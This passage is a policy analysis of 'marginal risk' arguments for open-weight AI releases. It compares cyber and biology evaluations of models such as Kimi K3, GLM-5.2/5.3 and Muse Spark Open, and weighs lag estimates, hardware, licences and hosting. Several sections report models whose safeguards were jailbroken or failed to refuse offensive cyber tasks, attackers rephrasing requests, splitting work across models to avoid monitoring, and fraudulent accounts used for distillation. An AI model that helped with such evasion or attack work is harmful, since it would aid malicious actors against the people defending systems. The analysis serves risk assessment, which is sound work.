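Supporters of the post-AI baseline would accept a model released yesterday, because its developer can't recall the copies people have already made. But it is difficult to find out what such a new model can do. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of its cyber abilities on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's assessment, followed on 29 September. A developer that wanted to cite GLM-5.3 before 17 September would have had neither assessment, and would probably have had to run its own tests.

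If a rule required independent evidence, the developer would have had to wait about a month, and might then have had to reject GLM-5.3 anyway. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They concluded that its weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a finding like this would be a reasonable ground for concern under the EU Code.

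### Models nobody can download yet

Some announced open-weight models are available as a service before their weights are published. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Until the weights came out, Kimi K3 was a closed model, and Moonshot could have decided not to publish them.

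The announced version of a model may also differ from the one people eventually download, as with Mistral Large 4. The preview of that model wasn't weaker than the released version on every test. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the released version scored 79% on what appears to be the same test.

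Expected models are even harder to rely on. The American start-up Reflection AI missed its early-2026 targets for publishing its first large model. In August, FutureSearch gave a median forecast of 25 January 2027, with an 80% range from mid-October 2026 to late October 2027. Reflection released the model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, at the start of that range. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points behind the leading open-weight model. A developer could have predicted the release date correctly and still been wrong to expect Beam to match the leading models.

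Still, the post-AI argument is about what would happen without the release, and that includes future releases. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in five months whatever the developer does, withholding the weights prevents at most five months of misuse. An expected model can therefore limit how long the release adds risk, but it can't reduce the added risk to zero.

### How long an equivalent takes to arrive

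Developers who argue that someone else will soon release an equivalent model need to estimate how soon. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such an estimate for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as each open-weight one, then counted the months between their release dates.

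AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, suited to skill levels from a technically minded novice to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. AISI gives the most detail on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged the results of ten runs per model.

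| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Seven months slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the cyber range than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has few ranges, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real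 lag may be slightly shorter.

Models that performed equally differed in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An equivalent model released five months later may therefore let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money.

The lag may have changed since July. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Fasano and colleagues suggest a shorter lag. They found that GLM-5.3 had strong exploit-building abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. But similar abilities are a looser standard than a matching score.

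Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps closed models made that spring. The estimate also does not predict whether they will repeat this newer jump.

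For a company considering publishing a leading closed model's weights on launch day, "soon" therefore means roughly half a year in cybersecurity. AISI's figures don't cover biology. The lag runs from the closed model's launch, so if it is five months and the company publishes the weights three months after launch, the expected wait is only two months. Most open-weight releases are less capable than the leading closed models. Muse Spark Open was already behind two Chinese open-weight models in general ability, so Meta would have needed a test of dangerous capabilities more than a forecast.

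### How much risk an early release adds

Suppose that publishing a model's weights adds 0.12 percentage points a year to the chance of a major cyberattack, and that another developer will publish an equivalent in five months regardless. The early release adds

0.12 × 5/12 = 0.05 percentage points.

After five months, attackers would have had an equivalent anyway. If the five conditions for the post-AI argument hold, the release adds nothing more.

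The addition would be 0.04 points with a four-month wait and 0.10 with a ten-month wait. A shorter wait makes each early release look less harmful, even though it also means attackers get dangerous abilities sooner.

Developers rarely know how long the wait will be. If there is a 60% chance that the equivalent arrives in five months and a 40% chance that it takes two years, the expected addition is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.126 points, more than twice the original figure. The developer should therefore use the probability-weighted average wait, which may be much longer than the most likely one. FutureSearch's forecast for Beam was skewed in this way, with a median wait of about five months but a 10% chance of more than a year.

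The calculation also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year. The early months could be worse because, according to AISI, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If an early release doubled the risk for five months because defenders had not finished their repairs, it would add 0.10 points instead of 0.05.

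### When developers count on each other

Suppose two developers have finished equivalent models but published neither. Each expects the other to publish in five months, so each reports an addition of 0.05 points and releases its weights today. Together they report 0.10 points. But if both had withheld their weights, attackers would have had neither model, so the releases together add 0.12 points in the first year and another 0.12 in the second. Each developer was right to expect the other to publish, but only because both made the same argument.

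The calculation also fails if every developer holds its model back until another publishes an equivalent it can cite. No equivalent then appears after five months, and the first developer to release its model adds 0.12 points a year for as long as the others would have kept waiting. We can't use AISI's lag to predict that wait, because it comes from a period when developers kept publishing.

A developer can avoid both errors by counting only releases that would happen regardless of what it does, and by explaining why it thinks they would. A rival's public promise to release a model is some evidence that it would do so regardless, but weak evidence of when. Ars Technica had reported that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but Meta took more than nine. A fixed baseline avoids the problem because neither developer can subtract the other's model, so both would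 report the same 0.12 points a year.

### Why the comparison needs a cut-off date

In October 2026, three companies announced or released large open-weight models within days of each other.

| Date | Event | Which of the three people could download |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Reflection announces Beam | None |
| 6 October | Mistral opens a preview of Large 4 | None |
| 15 October | Meta releases Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark Open |
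| 16 October | Reflection releases Beam | Muse Spark Open and Beam |
| 29 October | News reports confirm the release of Mistral Large 4's weights | All three |

Reflection announced Beam before it had finished testing the model for misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Mistral planned to spend about three weeks on testing and publish Large 4 on 27 October (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). If announced models counted, each of the three companies could have cited the other two companies' models and claimed to add no marginal risk, without anyone checking what attackers could download at the start of the month.

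Even if only released models count, moving the cut-off by a day can change the list. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam came out one day after Meta's Muse Spark Open. Reflection could have included Muse Spark Open with a cut-off of 15 October but not with one of 14 October. This probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, since Reflection's own figures already put Beam behind Kimi K3.

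The release date matters more for a model near the top. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that topped Mistral's cyber chart is labelled 1017. If the label stands for 17 October, Mistral could test against that version, but Meta and Reflection had already released their models.

A developer should state a cut-off date and name the exact version of each reference model that people could download on that date. It should choose the date before seeing the results, so that it can't move the date to include a convenient rival. Testing takes time, so other models may come out between the cut-off and the release. The developer can list these and say whether any of them would change its conclusion. It wouldn't normally need a new comparison for a delay of two days, but probably would for one of two months.

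### Why old models need new tests

A year-old score shows what a model could do with the tools and computing budget its testers used. An attacker who downloads the same model today can connect it to better agent software, fine-tune it with newer methods and let it work for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that developers and policymakers may underestimate models if they rely on lower-budget tests.

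In the earlier invented example, the new model scored 62 and the strongest existing one 58. Suppose the 58 is a year old, and the existing model scores 61 when retested with the tools used on the new one. The new model now adds one point instead of four. But the existing model is now 31 points above web search, which is past the imaginary regulator's 30-point limit. Retesting therefore makes this release look less important and the total risk look worse. Under a rule with set conditions, the existing model might also stop being an acceptable reference.

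The developer has to test both models the same way, as the shifting scores of Muse Spark 1.0 showed. In its lag analysis, AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to compare models from different periods. It then repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 20 times the computing allowance per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. That makes the July estimate more trustworthy, but another pair of models might respond differently to a larger allowance.

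An open-weight reference is easier to retest, because the weights stay the same and anyone who kept a copy can run them again. A company may have changed or withdrawn a closed model since the first test, leaving outsiders with only the old score.

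## Licence, hardware, hosting and country: when a model counts as available

Anyone retesting an old open-weight model needs a copy of the weights and computers that can run it. An attacker needs the same, unless a host (a company that runs the model on its own computers and gives customers access) offers the model. A published model may therefore be available to some people and not others, so a developer that cites one as a reference needs to consider who the attacker is in each threat scenario.

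"Available" can mean that someone has a legal right to use the model, can run it themselves, or can access it through a host. Any one of these can be true without the others, and how much each matters depends on the actor.

| Actor | Does the licence matter? | Can they run a very large model? | Would they use a host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding company | Yes | Often | Often |
| Lone novice | Hardly | Rarely | Probably, for lack of an alternative |
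| Organised criminal group | Hardly | Perhaps, on bought or rented machines | Only if the host's records don't worry it |
| State agency | No | Yes | Probably not for secret work |

If a new model's main danger is that it might help novices make a pathogen, a reference model that only state agencies can run does not justify the release. The same reference model could be suitable for a scenario about state hackers.

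### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open

Beijing-based Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as planned. Meta didn't cite K3 to justify releasing Muse Spark Open in October, but K3 would have been an obvious reference model, since it was already out and stronger in general ability.

| | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 816 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 1.56 terabytes | Over 1.6 terabytes as published, about 0.49 when compressed |
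| Hardware | 64 or more accelerators recommended; eight are enough | Two desktop computers, when compressed |
| Hosts that need a separate agreement | Those with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | The same |
| Forbidden uses | None listed, beyond a duty to obey the law | Military and critical infrastructure |
| Hosted access at release | Moonshot's own service and seven providers on OpenRouter | Seven platforms |

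Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI, to run the model efficiently. AMD (2026) had it working on eight of its own chips on the day the weights came out. A requirement for 64 would put K3 beyond most attackers, so a developer that quoted only the recommendation would make the model look less available than it is.

Muse Spark Open can run on desktops because people can compress it. As published, it stores each parameter in 16 bits and takes up slightly more memory than Kimi K3, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it shrinks to about 493 gigabytes. With the model's working memory included, that is slightly too much for one Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, so Apple split it across two. Kimi K3 can be compressed much less because it already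 uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, based on the 1.56-terabyte download size given in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

A Mac Studio with 512GB of memory cost at least $22,299 in November, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. At that price, two cost about $45,000 and four about $89,000. Four would have enough memory for Kimi K3's weights, though Apple did not try this. Second-hand servers with older, cheaper memory may cost less. A forum post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running K3 on them, but a proposal is weak evidence that this works at a useful speed. On memory alone, Kimi K3 seems to need two or three times as much equipment as Muse Spark Open, a much smaller gap than "64 accelerators against two desktops" suggests.

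Desktops are also slow for long tasks. Apple reports that four Mac Studios together generate about 36 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, which is faster than most people read. But when British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, they allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, according to TechInformed. Generating that many at 36 per second would take 32 days. A real attempt would take less time, because some of those tokens are text the model reads, which is quicker than generating it. Still, an attacker who wants to hit many targets at once would probably prefer a data centre.

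Apple measured the compressed model's speed and power use but not the quality of its answers, and compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A safety test of the full version may therefore overstate the capability available to a desktop user. A developer that advertises a desktop version should test that version too.

### How equal scores can hide added risk

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt a serious cyberattack if they had a suitable model that nobody could monitor. Twenty of them can run the reference model privately, and sixty could run a new model that is equally capable but fits on two desktops. If each attacker has a 1% chance of success, publishing the new model raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the two models would score the same on a capability test.

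The effect depends on what the other 40 can already do through a host. If they can use the reference model on a service that doesn't monitor its customers, the new model gives them little except privacy. If every host monitors well, most of the increase is real.

The difference between the actual models is probably smaller than in this example. Anyone who can spend $45,000 on two desktops could also rent data-centre chips for a while, and might well choose Kimi K3 because it is more capable. But Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop. A company that presents easier access as a major benefit to customers can't reasonably leave it out of its estimate of the benefit to attackers.

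If Moonshot had instead published Kimi K3 after Meta's Muse Spark Open, and the two models had the same capabilities, K3's greater hardware needs would have made the marginal-risk argument stronger, because nearly everyone able to run K3 could already have run the smaller model.

### What a licence can prevent

A company enforces a licence by threatening to sue violators or refusing to do business with them. This works on people the company can identify who have something to lose. A criminal group planning a break-in has already accepted the risk of prison, so it is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

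The main commercial limits on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are almost identical. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Riley (2026) describes the same threshold in Meta's licence in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Both licences let smaller firms use the model without a fee. Meta's "limited commercial terms" therefore don't make its model much less available to businesses than Kimi K3.

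Moonshot's commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, which it defines as use that doesn't make the model or its outputs available to anyone else. A gang's use of Kimi K3 for its own purposes would meet that definition. The gang would still break the clause about obeying the law, but Moonshot could enforce that clause only if it found out.

Meta's ban on military and critical infrastructure uses restricts lawful users more than malicious ones. An electricity grid operator that wanted to use Muse Spark Open might have to choose another model, but someone planning to attack the grid could ignore the ban. Such a restriction may reduce the benefits of a release without much reducing the risk of deliberate misuse.

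A restrictive licence is a poor reason to reject a reference model in a criminal scenario, because criminals can use the model anyway. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't count its own licence as a significant safeguard. Licences matter more when a developer estimates the benefits of a release. If a rival's licence shuts out the businesses that need a model most, an equivalent model with looser terms could help them a great deal.

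### Closed models as references for an open release

Suppose the new open-weight model in the earlier invented example had scored 75 in biology, the same as the closed model with its safeguards off. The developer might claim that the release adds no marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already for sale.

The closed model could add 45 points to the 30 an attacker scores with web search, but its safeguards withhold some of that help. If they withhold 80% of it, attackers can currently reach only 39, and the release adds 36 points. If they withhold 20%, attackers can reach 66, and the release adds 9. The developer's claim is true only if the safeguards withhold nothing.

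The agencies that tested Kimi K3 ran the American closed models with safeguards disabled, TechInformed reports, while the versions on sale have them on. The scores are useful for comparing what the models can do, but they overstate what a customer can get from the closed ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, so its score was much closer to what an attacker could use.

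Some safeguards on closed models fail, as a developer could point out. For example, o3 refused only 0.7% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Other safeguards clearly have an effect. Moonshot AI found that 10% of the tasks in one of its own coding benchmarks triggered the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that an ordinary customer can run into the safeguards, but not that they would stop a determined attacker, who would rephrase requests.

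Even if the closed model's refusals fail completely, its operator can still monitor customers and ban them. Someone using a downloaded model has no account to ban. If an attack on the closed model takes 50 requests and each has a 3% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of finishing before losing the account. They can open another account, but that takes effort and may leave more evidence.

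If the operator repairs the safeguards after three months, the closed model was a fair reference for those three months at most. The argument is weaker still if the developer releasing the open-weight model also owns the closed one, because it could fix the safeguards instead of citing their failure as a reason to publish.

A closed model with almost no safeguards is a better reference, and Kimi K3 was one between its launch on 16 July and the release of its weights. But Moonshot still controlled access during that period. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the company paused new sign-ups when demand exceeded its computing capacity, so people without an account couldn't get one during the pause, however weak the safeguards were.

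### Who can cut off access

As long as a model is available only from its developer, the developer's country matters a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) names a Beijing company as the provider of its apps and websites. The Chinese government can order that company to monitor users or close accounts, while the US government has much less power over it.

Once other companies have the weights, the host's country matters more. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to other companies. Databricks, also American, offers Kimi models under its own terms. Users of a Chinese model may therefore be using an American company that can see their requests, suspend their access and respond to an American court order. The host may not look for misuse, though, and Moonshot's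 licence doesn't require it to.

Hosts can also make a model more widely available than its developer could. US export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes open weights as a way for a company like Moonshot to gain influence even though it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself.

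In July the US government was debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. The new licence makes this easier, as Interconnected explains. Hosts could previously download a Kimi model and sell access without any contact with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who worked in the Biden administration, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban that. A court might treat the download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of the relevant powers.

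A contract with Moonshot is much easier to restrict. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies tied to "foreign adversaries" if it judges the transactions a national security risk. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would stop Americans from doing business with it. Nearly every cloud platform that resells models earns more than $20 million a year, so the licence would expose almost all large American hosts to these restrictions.

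Existing copies would keep working under either measure. Kimi K3 runs without contacting Moonshot, so nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch it off remotely. A ban would mainly affect companies that obey American law and people who depend on American hosts. An organised group with its own copy could keep using the model, as could anyone using a host in a country that didn't join the ban.

This affects how long Kimi K3 can serve as a reference. Suppose a ban removes it from American hosts, and half of the lone novices who were using it there don't find a substitute. If an American company then publishes an equivalent model, those novices regain what they lost, so the release adds risk from them even though Kimi K3 is still on thousands of computers. The release adds no risk from a well-equipped criminal group. The developer therefore needs to check access again, separately for novices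 and organised groups, if governments change the rules.

### When the rival learned from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Databricks likewise forbids its customers from using the outputs of Kimi models to train competing models.

By July 2026, the White House and Anthropic had both accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which could have helped it build Kimi K3. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. It also reports an earlier accusation by Anthropic involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot did not respond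 to questions about the allegations. The article is machine-written and misidentifies K3's licence, so these details need better support. If the account figures are right, they support the argument that closed models' safeguards can fail, because an organised group kept getting access on a huge scale, although Anthropic did detect the accounts.

An American developer that cites Kimi K3 may therefore be citing a model that got part of its ability from American models. This makes no difference to an attacker who has already downloaded K3, so the argument about present marginal risk depends on what K3 can do, regardless of where that ability came from.

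The argument about the future is more vulnerable. Developers sometimes say that a foreign rival will soon publish an equivalent model whatever they do. If the rival depends on distillation, the timing depends partly on how well American companies protect their own models. In the earlier example, a release five months ahead of the rival added 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a major cyberattack. If the rival needed distillation to publish that quickly, and better account checks lengthened the gap to 12 months, the release would add 0.12 percentage points. A developer that uses the five-month gap is assuming that those checks will fail.

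An open release also makes distillation easier. A company distilling a closed model has to keep opening accounts because the operator may close them, but it can run an open-weight model on its own machines and collect as many outputs as it likes. A strong American release could therefore help a Chinese developer produce its next model, which an American developer could then cite to justify another release. Each comparison might be accurate at the time, but the supposedly independent rival would partly be a product of earlier American releases. A developer should at least disclose any good evidence that the reference model it cites was distilled from its own models.

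### Would attackers switch, and would two models help more than one?

Even if an attacker could get the reference model, a new release leaves total misuse unchanged only if Williams and colleagues' three conditions also hold. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open provide some evidence on each condition.

**Awareness.** Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until about a year before Kimi K3, according to Interconnected, but the model's launch reached the front page of the New York Times. The British and American governments then announced that the model's safeguards didn't prevent offensive cyber work. A hacker who follows the news would probably know about the model, but a would-be bioterrorist might not, because a reputation for coding is weak evidence of ability in biology. Williams and colleagues add that bad actors may choose a famous model over a more capable one. If so, a release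 from a household name such as Meta could increase misuse even when a better but more obscure model is already out. Developers also spread awareness when they name a dangerous model as a reference and publish its scores.

**Switching models.** Switching between hosted models is often easy. Kimi K3's download page has instructions for running it behind the same kind of programming interface that OpenAI uses, so an attacker may only need to change a few lines in an existing tool. Both K3 and Muse Spark Open work with popular free software for running models. Switching to a privately run model is harder because of the hardware it needs, and Williams and colleagues think that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly. Moonshot AI also warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if someone switches to it mid-session from another model. An attacker can avoid this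 by starting a new session, but may lose some work.

These obstacles would deter a casual user more than a patient criminal. An attacker who has spent weeks fine-tuning one model and building tools around it also has more to lose by switching than a newcomer.

The condition that attackers gain nothing from combining models looks the least likely to hold. In Meta's own benchmark results, as Riley reports them, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. On a test of choosing among 220 tools and using them in the right order, Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 and beat every rival listed. An attacker might have Kimi K3 write the code and Muse Spark Open operate the tools. They could also send innocent-looking parts of a job to a fast hosted model and keep the incriminating parts on a private machine. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this concern, *Adversaries can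 Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt.

General benchmarks don't prove that Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would be better at attacks together than alone, and Moonshot's warning about switching mid-session suggests that combining them could be awkward. But suppose Kimi K3 solves 40 of 100 attack tasks alone, Muse Spark Open solves 35, and the two together solve 48. The usual post-AI calculation, max(40, 35) − 40, gives an increase of zero, even though the release has made eight more tasks solvable. A developer would find that increase only by testing the two models together.

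## Whether two models are comparable in the dangerous domain

Developers publish coding, mathematics and science scores for nearly every model they release, but far fewer results on weapons or cyberattacks. Models with similar general scores can differ in how dangerous they are, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains good evidence of this. The agency compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with three American closed models.

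| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

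GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics but scored little more than half as high on ExploitBench. The two models look equal on the general tests partly because those tests are too easy. When every model scores above 90%, a large difference in ability may show up as only a point or two.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skills. K3.1 Pro may therefore be much weaker at hacking than its coding scores suggest, even though those scores make it the obvious reference model for Amazon's Ergo. A cyber comparison should also include GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to Fasano and colleagues.

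An attacker might be able to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Anyone testing K3.1 Pro as a reference should therefore try fine-tuning it on the data Moonshot left out.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a good test of how far general ability predicts cyber ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that it scored close to the leading closed models on general benchmarks, but also notes a suspicion that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint cyber results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model launched and four days before its weights came out.

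The evaluation used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. The Last Ones is the simulated company network that AISI also used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

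| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Vulnerabilities taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

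The 76.2% comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the rest from the agencies.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the closed models on every measure, but the size of the gap varied. It got 60% as far through the network and earned 42% of the ExploitBench score, but it never achieved the one ExploitBench outcome that gives an attacker full control. That failure matters most for an attacker who needs a working browser exploit, while the 60% figure may be more relevant for one who wants help getting partway into a badly defended network.

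The choice of closed comparators matters just as much. The agencies compared K3 with the most recent frontier models, which they did not name. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32%, which is 44 points below the unnamed models but only six to nine points below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The smaller gap is approximate because scores varied between the two assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one.

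The closed models were tested with system-level safeguards switched off, so a malicious customer would get less from them than their scores suggest. K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

The agencies call the results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had a planted route to the target, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's one complete attack shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network when someone gives it a foothold, but a well-defended company is a much harder target.

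### When cyber tests disagree

Other testers have found the same sort of disagreement. The security company Irregular ran both Chinese models on a suite of multi-stage attacks and on FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended research tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved nothing on either. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a meaningful improvement on the multi-stage attacks but again no verified solves on FrontierCyber. A developer that reported only FrontierCyber could truthfully give the two models the same score, but only because the test was too hard for both.

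GLM-5.3 ranks above or below the same two rivals depending on the benchmark. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability, while the highest marks on ExploitBench require turning one into a working attack. GLM-5.3 could therefore be a fair reference for a new model whose main danger is finding flaws, but a poor one for a model that is unusually good at exploiting them.

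Averaging the tests hides this. CAISI combines its results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it ten times in eleven, or 91% of the time.

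The formula gives each model a single ability, θ, so a model with a higher θ should do better on every task. But in CAISI's own results, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by five points on CTF-Archive and lost to it by more than 16 on ExploitBench. CAISI fits cyber tasks separately from general ones, which is better than using a single overall index, but two models with equal cyber ability on its chart may still be good at different attacks. The chart is useful for choosing candidates, which a developer should then compare on the tasks in its own threat scenarios.

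### Biology needs its own evidence

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not cover biology. If a new model equals K3 at hacking, we can infer almost nothing about whether it equals K3 at helping someone grow a virus, because one developer may have trained on far more virology or removed it from the training data. Tse and colleagues therefore adopt separate red lines for cyber offence and biological threats. A developer may need to cite different reference models for cybersecurity and biology, and may find a suitable one for only one domain.

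There is some evidence on how GLM-5.2 compares in cyber and biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in both domains, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses).

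In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required the same kinds of skill without the malicious wording. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models and more often than American ones. So GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when the user admits to bad intentions, which few attackers need to do.

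These refusal results don't measure how good the help is. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that a model that answers with "confident nonsense" gives no uplift. A developer that cites a rival's low refusal rate as evidence of equal danger has shown only that the rival model complies as readily as its own.

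A lower harm score can reflect more refusals rather than lower ability. *SciHazard* (2026) scored 31 models on the harmfulness of their answers to dangerous scientific questions. Open models averaged 1.41 and closed ones 0.94, but closed models refused 58% of the questions and open ones 44%. Among the answers they did give, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.63 and 2.49. Most of the difference in harm scores therefore came from refusals, which someone with the weights can train away.

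Filters can distort a knowledge test even more. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 correctly answered 88.9% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered only 26.4%. But a filter had blocked 757 of Sonnet's questions. Sonnet scored 65.1% on the rest, though that score covers a different mix of questions from K3's. Filters can also distort results for an open-weight model if testers use it through its developer's website. Moonshot's service returned blank answers to 93% of the harmless questions that Agarwal took from the test.

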